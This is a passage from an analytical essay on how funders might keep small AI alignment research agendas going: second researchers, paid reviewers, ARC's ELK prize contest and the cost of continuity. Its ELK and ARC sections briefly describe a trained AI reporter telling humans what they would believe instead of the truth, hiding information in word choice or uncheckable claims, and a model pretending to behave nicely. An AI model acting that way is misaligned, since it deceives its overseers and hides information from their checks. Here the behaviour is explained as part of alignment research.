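where *I*(*A*; *B* | *C*) is the information that *A* gives about *B* to someone who already knows *C*, and ε is a small permitted error.

The central theorem has a short proof when the error is zero. Suppose *X* and *Y* each determine some variable Γ on their own. Then, given Λ, *X* and *Y* share at least the information in Γ, so the uncertainty about Γ that remains once Λ is known can't exceed *I*(*X*; *Y* | Λ). If Λ satisfies mediation exactly, that quantity is zero, and Γ is a function of Λ. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives an alternative proof of the theorem, worked out as an exercise in understanding it. A funder could set a candidate the same exercise as a simple check on whether they have learned the mathematics, though it wouldn't test whether they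 can choose the next problem.

At the end of 2024, Wentworth estimated that working with Lorell roughly tripled his own productivity. If he is right, a funder that doubled its spending got more than double the research, even before counting any protection against his departure. But this is one man's guess about a colleague he likes, and it measures how much faster Lorell makes Wentworth, which is the benefit of a good assistant. How much Lorell would get done without Wentworth matters more for continuity, and nobody has published an estimate of that. Wentworth's estimate also implies that he would lose two-thirds of his output if Lorell left, so the agenda now depends heavily on both of them.

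### A broken proof

The best public evidence of what Lorell can do alone comes from a mistake in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which Wentworth and Lorell wrote in August 2025. It claimed that the redundancy condition roughly survives when the hidden variable is replaced by a fresh random draw conditioned on the data. Wentworth and Lorell had relied on this claim for a larger result, described in the post introducing *Natural Latents*, that wherever a natural latent with some randomness of its own exists, there is also one that the data determine completely, which gives much cleaner guarantees.

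In October two researchers, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, showed that the claim was wrong. At one point Wentworth and Lorell thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. About two weeks after the correction, Lorell published a repair under his name alone, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025). The pair had nearly always measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another. Lorell instead used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, whose square root behaves like an ordinary distance, so the error after several steps can't exceed the sum of the errors at each step. With that change he showed that resampling approximately preserves both redundancy and mediation. The failed proof had covered only redundancy.

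Gillen and Harwood kept working too. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* says they were still trying to prove the larger result. They thought it was probably true because it holds when the error is zero, it seems to hold under the Jensen–Shannon measure, and they had found no counterexample after a long search.

| Test | Lorell | Gillen and Harwood |
|---|---|---|
| Published without Wentworth | Yes, the October repair | Yes |
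| Chose a problem independently | Not shown: he was repairing a joint proof | Partly: they started from the pair's claim |
| Corrected Wentworth's work | Partly: he repaired an error that others had found | Yes |
| Knows the reasoning behind the published work | Yes, from years of working together | Probably much less |

On the public evidence, the two outsiders do slightly better than Lorell, the partner, on the first three tests. This is partly unfair to him, because he and Wentworth publish most things jointly and a reader can't tell who thought of what. During the repair he also found numerical counterexamples to the most general form of a conjecture the pair hoped to use, so he can evidently test shared ideas as well as build on them. A funder would learn more from talking to both men for an hour than from the by-lines.

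The episode also shows a limit of paying for a close partner, since two people who have learned to think alike will sometimes make the same mistake. Both authors missed the error. Earlier, they had spent three or four months trying to turn the theory into an image editor, which both later concluded was a pretty major mistake.

If Wentworth left now, the hard part for Lorell would be choosing a direction. Wentworth (2025) reports in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that their main focus has moved from natural latents to a search for the next "foothold", which he calls wide open and very exploratory. In one part of the search, they look for features of physical systems that make certain summaries the right ones, as energy, volume and particle count are for a gas. In the other, they look inside trained neural networks for regularities in how the networks represent the world. Wentworth writes these plans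 every year, in the first person plural but under his own name. Few leads leave anything like these plans, which would greatly help a successor because they list the open problems and explain why he thinks each one matters.

A second researcher would also have other people to talk to. Arb's *Natural abstractions* entry estimates that one to ten full-time equivalents work on the agenda, and it lists work by Sam Eisenstat and Abram Demski on condensation, a separate theory of concepts. The entry doesn't name Aysajan Eziz, Wentworth's former apprentice. This is weak evidence that Eziz has moved on, since the review misses people, but a funder should expect some apprentices to do so.

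### Kosoy's agenda

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda would be harder to hand over. Its theory of agents is meant to cover both humans and AI systems and to define what it means for one agent to be aligned with another. An ordinary Bayesian learner's guarantees usually assume that one of its hypotheses is true. Infra-Bayesianism, a central tool of the agenda, uses sets of probability distributions so some guarantees still hold when the truth is outside everything the learner has considered. One outside theorist who found the framework fairly convincing thought a single sequence of posts might be its only understandable introduction.

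Arb Research names three people on the agenda: Kosoy, Gergely Szücs and a researcher who writes as Diffractor. Having three people is better than having one, but we can't tell from a list of names whether Szücs or Diffractor could set the agenda's direction.

In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $140,000 for Kosoy's laboratory, CORAL, less than a third of what it recommended for Wentworth and Lorell. Kosoy's stipend under her earlier two-year arrangement was about $100,000 a year. At that rate, $140,000 would pay one person for about 17 months, or three people for less than six, before overhead. CORAL has other funders, but this grant alone couldn't pay for a lead and a full-time successor for a year.

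The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), a nonprofit that has also tried to draw people to Kosoy's agenda, was listed for $82,000 in the same round, made up of a $60,000 early award and a $22,000 matching pledge. All of it was for general support, so ALTER could spend it on other work.

Prizes and salaries attract different people to an agenda like this. A prize pays for a finished result, so it favors people who already know the mathematics. It may find a second researcher whom the lead has never met, but it doesn't help a promising graduate student who needs a year's rent while learning the theory. A salary covers that year, but the funder loses the money if the student turns out to be unsuited to the work. For an agenda that has three people and is hard to learn, a salary seems the better use of scarce money, with a small prize to find candidates.

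### Mentored programmes

The mentoring programme MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a cheaper way to look for successors. A lead can see how several people handle real problems over a few months before anyone commits to a long-term salary. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $289,000 for MATS in 2025, all on the advice of its main-track evaluators.

A fellowship programme has different aims from a funder worried about one agenda. If a fellow works with a theorist for three months and then joins a company's interpretability team, the programme has succeeded, but the theorist still has no successor. Placement figures are therefore of little use to this funder. The funder should instead ask how many of each mentor's fellows publish again on that mentor's questions after the stipend ends, since an average across mentors would hide agendas that nobody stays with.

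Even a low rate might be enough. Suppose a lead mentors six fellows a year and one in ten wants to continue and can. The lead would find a second researcher about every 20 months on average. But the fellow would need a salary immediately, and the funder would lose most of the benefit if the next grant round were six months away. The funder could agree in advance to pay for one such person, which would cost nothing until the lead found somebody.

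### When the lead goes

Even a good second researcher will probably get less done after the lead leaves. The study of inventors whose collaborators died young found larger losses among those who had worked most with the collaborator who died. In an alignment agenda, the person who worked most with the lead would be the second researcher, who is also the person best prepared to continue the work.

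A funder should therefore expect a slump and not treat it as proof that the agenda is finished. If the theorist's partner had a grant that ended two months after her departure, he would have to apply for renewal when he was least productive, and without her name on the application. Guaranteeing his pay for 12 months from the day the lead leaves would get him through the slump before he had to apply. He will also need someone to argue with. Part of the lead's unspent stipend could pay for a new junior colleague, and a lead who has only changed jobs can still take his calls.

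### Ambition, teaching time and joint departures

Able juniors tend to prefer their own ideas. Gillen could correct Wentworth's mathematics, but he is also the only person Arb Research names on a separate corrigibility agenda, and there is no reason to think he would drop that to take on someone else's. The tests make this worse, since a person who chooses problems independently is more likely to choose one outside the agenda. Someone with no ideas of their own would be easier to keep but couldn't take over, so the only solution I see is to look for someone whose own ideas fall within the agenda's questions, and to let them disagree with the lead about the answers.

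Training also uses up the lead's time, which the funder was trying to protect. If the theorist teaches one day a week, that uses $30,000 of her annual stipend, so a $150,000 colleague really costs $180,000. Her remaining four days would have to become 25% more productive to restore her old output. Wentworth's estimate suggests that a good match can raise her productivity by far more than that, but a bad one will waste a year of her time. The funder can limit the loss with a three-month trial, and shouldn't press a lead who doesn't want to teach, because a reluctant teacher will produce an assistant at best, rather than a colleague.

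Finally, one employer may hire both. A company that wants the lead's method has good reason to hire the partner too, and people who enjoy working together often prefer to move together, as several of Timaeus's leaders did when they joined Resolution. The agenda may continue at the new employer, but the funder will have no say in whether it does. Wentworth and Lorell had their grants recommended in the same round and share a host, so both could be looking for money at the same time. Staggering the two grants by six months would cost almost nothing, and one would still have a salary while the other decided what to do next, though a determined employer could still hire both. Someone at another institution who knows the agenda, as Gillen and Harwood know natural latents, is less likely to leave at the same time as the lead.

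## Should funders pay reviewers and critics of a small agenda?

When the hypothetical theorist left, nobody else could confirm that she was close to proving her main theorem. Her funder could have avoided this by paying someone to read her work as she did it. The funder would then have had a second opinion on whether the agenda deserved to continue, and at least one other person would have understood part of it.

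Grant reviewers examine an agenda much less closely than a reader paid to review it can. They read plans for work that nobody has done yet, compare them with many others and usually move on after the decision. A paid reader can spend days on finished results, check the proofs, question the lead and write an assessment that the funder can still consult years later.

Paying readers costs little compared with a second salary. Suppose a funder pays two readers $150 an hour for 30 hours each, and the theorist spends a week answering their questions. The fees come to $9,000 and her week uses about $2,900 of her stipend, so the review costs about 8% of a year's grant. The readers will understand far less than a full-time colleague would, but they could tell the funder whether the proof was nearly finished.

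### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

The best-documented example is Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of agent foundations research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Open Philanthropy found the work hard to assess because it often fell outside any academic subfield and few people had the right background. It asked MIRI for five noteworthy papers or results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, because it wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute.

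The four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two advisers and one or two outside reviewers read each of the four written papers. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student. The fifth result, on logical induction, was confidential and not yet written up, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed it, after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The advisers and the staff responsible for the grant then met for a day to compare their impressions.

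Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked the advisers and the outsiders different questions. He asked the outsiders about the quality of the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and what the results added to the understanding of reasoning. He asked the advisers to judge how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda, whatever they thought of that agenda, and then how much it would help with AI risk to get more results like these. This division made sense because a mathematician can check a proof without having a view on AI.

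Beckstead also asked MIRI to predict the verdicts before the reviews began. Soares (2016), who made the forecasts as MIRI's executive director, published them in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*.

| Paper | Forecast chance of a "good" outside verdict | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" (proof software that reasons about its own proofs) | 10% | Technically impressive and exceptionally well written |
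| "Inductive Coherence" (probabilities for unproved mathematical claims) | 20% | Not very impressive, though one outsider was enthusiastic about the general area |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" (learning to predict when answers arrive late) | 8% | One outsider found gaps in the proofs, and the other thought it added very little |
| "Optimal Predictors" (an unpublished draft by Vanessa Kosoy on approximation) | 25% | Very mixed |

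Soares was right to expect a cool reception overall, but he gave the second-lowest odds to the paper that reviewers liked best. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the "Asymptotic Convergence" result incorrect. An outside reviewer found that its main proof applied a bound that holds for a fixed number to a random quantity. The reviewer suspected that the authors could repair the proof with considerable effort, and Jessica Taylor, a co-author, posted clarifications. A funder that pays for this kind of review gets some of the benefit of a replication, because a competent outsider has gone through the argument line by line.

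Open Philanthropy's questions to outside reviewers could also have shown a funder where to start looking for a successor, although it didn't ask them for that reason. Its *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows that the form asked who else could pursue similar questions and how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results. The reviewer of the reflection paper named several related projects and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such work immediately, and that universities could train a few more each year if they chose to.

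### The $500,000 grant and MIRI's reply

Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. Its advisers compared the combined output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has dominated AI since then, so that scenario now looks more likely.

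The funder gave MIRI $500,000, with a strong chance of renewal after a year. It had considered and rejected giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It was unsure of its own verdict, partly because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. It also wanted more people and a wider range of approaches in the field, and gave MIRI credit for describing the alignment problem early. Part of the grant recognised the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

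MIRI (2016) described the reviews as generally negative and most of the criticism as reasonable. Its main objection was that reviewers had missed how "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" fitted together. The method in "Inductive Coherence" keeps probabilities consistent with the logical relations between claims. For example, if two claims can't both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1, even before anyone knows which is true. The method in "Asymptotic Convergence" learns from patterns, so after enough digits of π it should assign equal probabilities to 3 and 5 for a distant digit it hasn't calculated. The simplest ways of doing these two things conflict, and MIRI's attempts to combine them led to logical induction, a more general way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims.

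An outsider who read only one of the papers was unlikely to see this. Soares hadn't found either paper particularly compelling alone, and had counted them as a single result when he listed MIRI's best work. Reviewers of a theoretical agenda should therefore read related papers together and hear from the lead why they belong together. MIRI had warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without more discussion than they had time for. The warning was fair, but a group with no good results could give the same one, so a funder can't count it in the agenda's favour.

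### One favourable reader

About a year later the funder raised its support to $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier rate. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), this was the largest contribution MIRI had ever received. The increase was largely due to one very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy (2017) described the unnamed reviewer as a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding in the field. It had not previously found anyone similarly qualified who was similarly excited about MIRI's research.

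Most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. The new review persuaded it only that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. In 2017, Dewey put the chance that work on the agenda would prove very helpful at about 10%. Such a chance can justify a grant if the benefit would be large enough, and the favourable review made it more credible. Open Philanthropy also worried less by then that a big grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had made several others in the field.

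Still, a single reader having so much influence is uncomfortable after twelve people took part in the first review. The new reader saw the result that most of the twelve had not, which partly justifies the extra weight. But the funder had been looking for someone with high standing who liked the work, and a funder that keeps looking will eventually find one for many agendas. It would be safer to choose the next reader before knowing their opinion, and to publish a negative review as readily as a positive one.

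Open Philanthropy used its written reasoning again in 2019, when it granted MIRI $2,652,500 over two years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, 2019). A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements, but Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic case for and against MIRI much as it had in earlier write-ups.

### Prizes for proposals and counterexamples

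A funder can also invite strangers to try to solve a problem and pay only for the best attempts. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) did this in early 2022 with its problem of eliciting latent knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem using a model that predicts what cameras will show. If a thief takes a diamond and leaves a convincing picture in front of the camera, the model's internal calculations may reflect the theft even though its predicted video looks normal. ARC wanted a way to train a "reporter" that answers questions about what really happened, but training could instead produce one that gives the answers a person watching the video would believe.

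The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the known counterexamples, situations where earlier training methods would fail. Any proposal that survived all of them could win $5,000. A proposal that ARC hadn't thought of could win $50,000 if it was promising enough or took a new idea to defeat. ARC would also pay for new counterexamples. It offered to answer basic questions and comment on rough outlines because it wanted more people to understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

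The largest group of winning entries proposed some version of rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI system with some other task. ARC first objected that the reporter could hide extra information in its choice of words. Entrants responded by removing everything but the meaning of an answer. ARC then pointed out that the reporter could hide information in claims nobody could check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. A reader who works through such an exchange learns why the obvious fixes fail, which a lead's published papers often leave out.

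ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, according to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. The total was $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal. Several entries contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. This is mildly good news about the lead, since it suggests Christiano and his colleagues had not missed much that was easy to find. The contest also introduced people to the problem quickly; one entrant needed about five hours to learn it and another hour to write a proposal.

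A funder could not learn from the contest whether the problem was worth solving, because ARC wrote the rules, judged the entries and paid only for work that accepted its way of posing the question. The same money would have paid a second researcher for almost 22 months at the hypothetical theorist's rate. The contest was probably better value for finding people, which was one of its purposes, but a salary would have been better value for teaching one of them the agenda in depth.

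At least one other group, the AI research organisation EleutherAI, took up the question with its own project on what models represent internally. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* credits Christiano and ARC with identifying the problem, but gives no sign that the prizes led to the project.

### A critic from inside the agenda

David Matolcsi, who wrote *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), worked on the agenda as an ARC employee from October 2023 to January 2025. Soon after he joined, he volunteered to write public explanations of the agenda, including its difficulties, and ARC supported him even though much of what he wrote was negative. He finished the posts after leaving, while working for the European AI Office, and published them as personal opinions. So ARC paid him while he learned most of what the critique draws on, and no outside funder appears to have commissioned it.

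One of Matolcsi's main objections was that he saw no good rule for deciding how much effort to spend explaining each fact about a model. ARC hoped to explain a model's behaviour well enough to notice when the model behaved well for the wrong reason. But some facts, such as "Obama" often following "Barack" in text, have no deeper explanation. A method that accepts such facts without explanation might also accept "this model always behaves nicely when asked" and miss a model that is only pretending. Requiring it to explain everything may use up its computing power on details that don't matter.

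Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had already named finding good enough explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk. But Matolcsi's version of the criticism was specific enough to change an ARC researcher's position. The researcher first argued that the group could postpone the issue of unexplained facts, then conceded that it could not avoid the issue in any realistic use and that it made sense to work on both questions in parallel.

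In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a fuller answer. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and takes facts as given only when they come from outside data. It prefers the simplest such facts, which should rule out one as complicated as "this model always behaves nicely". The researcher thought this removed the need to divide up the effort in the way Matolcsi feared, and described the new plan as more ambitious but easier to prove wrong. The posts may have contributed to the change, or ARC may have made it anyway, but either way a funder could now ask for tests of a claim that had been vague a year earlier.

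### Who is competent and independent enough?

About 20 people in the world are ready to start a project like the reflection paper, so a funder may struggle to find even one reviewer. Open Philanthropy found only one outside reviewer for that paper, and one of its own advisers admitted being poorly qualified to judge the technical side. Splitting the review makes the search easier, because a logician can check the theorem and a machine learning researcher can say whether it would matter.

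A reader can also misunderstand an agenda even after a lot of effort. Partway through his 100 hours, Dewey wrote down what he thought MIRI had told him, and Soares found many misunderstandings in it. Soares later wished he had asked Dewey to explain the ideas back to him much more often. Matolcsi worked at ARC for over a year and still couldn't describe its plans in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood them most fully. For a funder interested in continuity, it is worth paying someone every year to explain the agenda back to its lead. If nobody can do this to the lead's satisfaction, the agenda still depends on the lead, however many people have read the papers.

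Most people who know the subject well also want money or jobs from the same few institutions. A critic may go easy on a friend, or on a lead who might later review the critic's application. Open Philanthropy asked for newer papers partly to avoid a conflict of interest, because Christiano had collaborated with MIRI on earlier work. Holden Karnofsky, who helped make Open Philanthropy's decision on MIRI, later sat on ARC's board and entered the ARC contest. ARC would have awarded him $15,000, but his board seat made him ineligible.

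Funders can reduce the pressure on critics by keeping reviews anonymous and paying the same fee whatever the verdict, though in a field this small a lead can sometimes guess who wrote a review. University professors from outside the field have less to lose, since alignment funders don't pay their salaries, but they are also the most likely to reject the agenda's starting assumptions.

### When outsiders reject the premises

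Soares thought MIRI and the advisers disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to align very capable AI systems without a theory of how they reason, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI arrived first. Checking proofs would not have settled either question. An outsider who thinks advanced AI will be easy to control will give a low rating to almost any theory that assumes it will be hard.

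Open Philanthropy asked its advisers whether the obstacle that MIRI described was real, and how much the reflection paper would help if it were. One adviser doubted that the obstacle existed but said that if it did, the paper was a meaningful step forward. This answer is more useful than a low overall score because a funder who disagrees with the adviser about the obstacle can still use the adviser's judgment of the paper.

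Dewey also had a reason not to treat outside indifference as decisive. MIRI's work on decision theory had few supporters among professional philosophers, but he thought it was a significant advance, mostly because of what a few philosophers who had studied it carefully told him. He gave more weight to the cool response to agent foundations because no comparable group of careful readers was enthusiastic about it at the time. A funder should care more about what the most careful readers think than about how many people are interested.

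### The damage a bad review can do

A hostile review could end a promising agenda just before it succeeds. MIRI announced the $500,000 grant while it was still writing up logical induction, the result that later brought it much more money. If the reviewers' scores had led to no grant at all, MIRI would have survived on its reserves of about $2.5 million, which covered more than a year's spending. A lone theorist with no reserves might have taken another job before publishing.

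Published criticism can also influence other donors. In MIRI's fundraiser that autumn, 251 donors gave $589,248, about $160,000 less than the target, though further donations soon closed the gap. The review may have put some people off, or others may have assumed that Open Philanthropy would now cover MIRI's costs, but we can't tell which from the total.

The timing of a review matters as much as its content. If a funder commissions it with a year of the grant left, the lead has time to respond, finish a result or find other money. A review commissioned a month before renewal leaves little time for any of these, so it in effect lets an outside reviewer close the agenda. It also helps to publish the lead's reply alongside the review, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI's. A funder can also make the opposite mistake and keep paying for years because it once found an enthusiastic reviewer. In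 2024, MIRI's own leaders, not a reviewer, decided to stop running its agent foundations team.

### Do critics take agendas over?

No critic in these cases is known to have continued an agenda after its lead left. Open Philanthropy kept its outside reviewers anonymous, so readers of the public reviews can't trace what they did next. Christiano, the most optimistic of Open Philanthropy's advisers, built his own agenda. When ARC's new answers appeared in 2026, a reply apparently from Matolcsi said he was no longer up to date enough to engage with them.

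Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood came closer, since they kept working on natural latents after correcting Wentworth and Lorell, but neither Wentworth nor Lorell had left. Jacob Hilton won one of ARC's prizes in 2022, two years before he took over from Christiano. He had entered a proposal rather than a critique, and he must have learned much more about the agenda from working as a researcher at ARC than from the contest.

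A funder should therefore not count a paid reader as a successor, though the reader can help a successor get started. If the hypothetical theorist's funder had paid for a few extra hours in the reviewer's contract, the reviewer could have told a candidate which lemmas looked solid and which step of the main proof the theorist had never managed to explain.

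## When is it worth paying to keep an agenda alive?

When the hypothetical theorist takes her new job, her funder can also let the agenda end and spend the $150,000 a year on someone else's idea. The old agenda has just lost the person who understood it best, so the new idea doesn't have to be very good to be the better bet. Her choice to do something else may also be evidence against the agenda. A successor whose salary depends on the agenda will probably be slower to admit that it has stalled.

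A less obvious argument is that a lead can put other people off the same questions, and so can the colleagues who stay behind.

### When star scientists die

The best evidence for this comes from biomedicine. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. For each paper a scientist had led in the last five years of life, they used an algorithm that compares titles, abstracts and keywords to find the papers closest to it in subject, and treated each cluster as a subfield. They then compared how publication changed after the death in these 3,076 subfields and in 31,142 matched subfields of similar scientists who were still alive. They left out the eminent scientists' own papers, so any change came from other people.

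Papers by the star's former co-authors fell by about 21%. Papers by everyone else rose by about 9%, and by the fifth year this increase had fully made up for the co-authors' decline. The extra papers were also unusually influential.

| Long-run citation rank of papers by non-collaborators | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom three quarters | Between −3% and +3%, indistinguishable from zero |
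| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Most of the growth came from people who had hardly worked in the subfield before. They studied its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere.

Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. After a star died, outsiders' papers rose by 13% in subfields where the star had more citations than the median, and by about 4% where the star had fewer, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. The stars had not kept outsiders out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge NIH grant applications, and another three edited journals.

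Outsiders also seemed to enter the subfield less when the star's collaborators sat on funding panels or received a large share of its grants, though these comparisons are imprecise and show only correlations. Funding a second researcher may therefore discourage outsiders too, because that person would be a close collaborator of the lead, paid to continue the lead's approach.

It is uncertain whether science as a whole gained. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their new papers replaced work they would have done on other subjects. In an earlier working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". In the published article, they call the effect on welfare ambiguous and suggest that gatekeeping may help a field in its early days, when people need shared assumptions and methods to build on. Many alignment agendas are at that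 stage.

### Funding that outlasts the evidence

Funders can also keep paying after other scientists have lost interest. Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023), in *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, followed 28,504 biomedical subfields and measured how far each one's ideas spread beyond the people who produced them. They defined a collapse as an extreme drop in citations over two years. A collapse was more likely when most of the citations came from authors close to the original group. Subfields whose spread was one standard deviation below average had about 74% higher odds of collapse than those one standard deviation above.

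Subfields where star scientists wrote a larger share of the papers collapsed more often. More than 80% of the collapsed subfields still produced papers acknowledging new grants afterwards, and funding fell much more slowly than it had risen.

The collapse may also have hurt the people who joined late. Researchers who had published in a subfield shortly before it collapsed were less productive five and ten years later than those who had published in it earlier. A second researcher on a failing agenda could face the same problem. Besides the funder's $100,000 a year, the hire puts several years of that researcher's career at risk, so the funder should tell candidates about its doubts before they accept.

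An alignment funder can ask who uses the work, but citation counts are a poor way to find out. An agenda with two researchers and a dozen readers would have few citations even if it were right, and a drop in citations doesn't refute it. It is more informative to ask whether anyone outside the lead's circle has tried to use the results, and what happened when they did.

### Are there outsiders waiting?

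The finding about star scientists depends on a large supply of people who could enter a subfield. US medical schools and academic medical centres had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, while roughly 600 people work in technical AI safety. When the star died, the affected biomedical subfields had an average of 76 papers, 68 of them by people who had never published with the star. The tiling agents agenda had only two listed outputs in 2025 from people other than Abram Demski.

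Azoulay and colleagues warned against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences. They guessed that fields where people work alone or in very small groups might change with less friction, but that would help only if someone wanted to enter. When they compared scientists by eminence, they found no clear increase in outside work after a less prominent one departed. This gives little reason for hope, because the lead of a small alignment agenda is more often obscure than eminent enough to deter outsiders.

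More people could take up an agenda that is close to ordinary machine learning, and they don't have to wait for anyone to leave. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed more than 5,000 machine learning researchers through the rise of deep learning after 2012. Researchers who stuck to their earlier subjects published more papers, but their work had less citation impact once the field had changed. Previously successful scientists and members of established teams adapted more slowly, which gave lower-status researchers an opening while the old leaders were still active.

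So a funder that keeps an agenda alive during such a shift may be preserving skills that are losing value. But these are correlations, and citations partly reflect fashion. An alignment theorist may have a good reason to work on something that most machine learning researchers ignore, but because they ignore it, few of them would take over from her.

Open-source software gives a rough idea of how often newcomers rescue abandoned work. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) examined 36,464 GitHub projects. Of the 32,689 that had lost all their core developers at least once, 27% attracted a new one, and the rescue nearly always depended on a single person. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) found a higher rate, 41%, among 315 abandoned projects that had been popular.

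Both figures are probably too high for alignment theory. Avelino and colleagues surveyed 33 of the developers who took over and found that they did so mainly because they used the software themselves. Hardly anyone relies on an unfinished theorem in the same way. The developers' main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the code. A funder can help with both by offering a salary and making sure a newcomer gets the lead's notes.

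### The price of a second researcher

The numbers in this example are invented, and a funder should substitute its own. The theorist has a 20% chance of leaving each year, as in the earlier team example, so she has a 48.8% chance of having left after three years. Her funder hires a second, more junior researcher at $100,000 a year. His yearly risk of leaving is also 20% and is independent of hers, so he has a 51.2% chance of still being there after three years. The chance that she has left by then and he has stayed is 0.488 × 0.512, or 25.0%.

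If half of the second researchers who stayed could carry on alone, spending $300,000 would raise an agenda's chance of surviving by 12.5 percentage points, which works out to $2.4 million for each agenda saved. A funder that did this for eight agendas would expect four of the leads to stay anyway. In about three of the other cases, the second researcher would leave too or be unable to continue alone, and in the remaining one the agenda would survive because of the money.

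The table changes one input at a time.

| Invented change | Continuity gained (percentage points) | Cost per agenda saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | $2.4 million |
| Both people have a 10% yearly risk of leaving | 9.9 | $3.0 million |
| Both have a 30% yearly risk | 11.3 | $2.7 million |
| The lead's risk is 20%, the second researcher's 10% | 17.8 | $1.7 million |
| Four in five second researchers could carry on alone | 20.0 | $1.5 million |
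| One in four could | 6.2 | $4.8 million |
| In 30% of the lead's departures, both leave together | 8.7 | $3.4 million |
| An outsider would take over 27% of the time anyway | 9.1 | $3.3 million |
| Only half of agendas deserve to continue | 6.2 | $4.8 million |

When the lead and the successor have the same risk of leaving, changing that risk can't make the protection much cheaper. If the risk is low, the funder seldom needs the successor, and if it is high, the successor has usually left too. The chance that the lead leaves and the successor is still there can't exceed 25%, and a 20% yearly risk already puts it almost exactly at that maximum. A funder gets more from choosing a successor who is likely to stay, or from making it easier for the successor to stay.

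Competence also matters a great deal. If the second researcher clearly couldn't carry on alone, the continuity argument for paying him has gone.

Each worthwhile agenda saved costs $9.4 million if both people leave together in 30% of the lead's departures, outsiders would rescue 27% of agendas anyway, and only half of agendas deserve to continue. The cost falls to about $1.1 million if the two never leave together, outsiders would rescue no agendas, every agenda deserves to continue, and the second researcher has a 10% yearly risk of leaving and an 80% chance of being able to carry on. The range is wide because nobody has good figures for any of these inputs in alignment research.

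### What the second researcher does meanwhile

These prices are too high in one respect, because they ignore the second researcher's own research. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the theorist's work is worth her $150,000 annual stipend and his is worth half as much, or $225,000 over three years. Teaching him takes one day a week of her time, which costs $90,000 over the same period, so his net contribution is $135,000. The other $165,000 of his salary pays for continuity, and the cost per agenda saved falls from $2.4 million to $1.3 million.

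If his work were worth about 87% as much as hers, it would cover both his salary and the time she spends teaching him, and the protection against her leaving would cost nothing extra. John Wentworth estimated that a partner tripled his productivity, which would put a pair like his far above that threshold. A funder should therefore first ask whether it would hire this person if the lead were certain to stay. If so, it doesn't need the continuity argument.

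If not, the funder has to decide whether saving an agenda is worth $1.3 million. The value saved is the head start that the second researcher has over a newcomer. The funder can't count the full value of the work the second researcher does after taking over, because it would have to pay for that work too and could have spent the money on something else.

If the theorist had worked for five years on $150,000 a year, her whole agenda would have cost $750,000. Someone who started again from her papers could probably recover most of it for less. Paying $1.3 million therefore makes sense only if nobody would ever restart the agenda, if it is much more valuable than its cost, or if a delay of a few years would do serious harm.

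### Paying for another agenda instead

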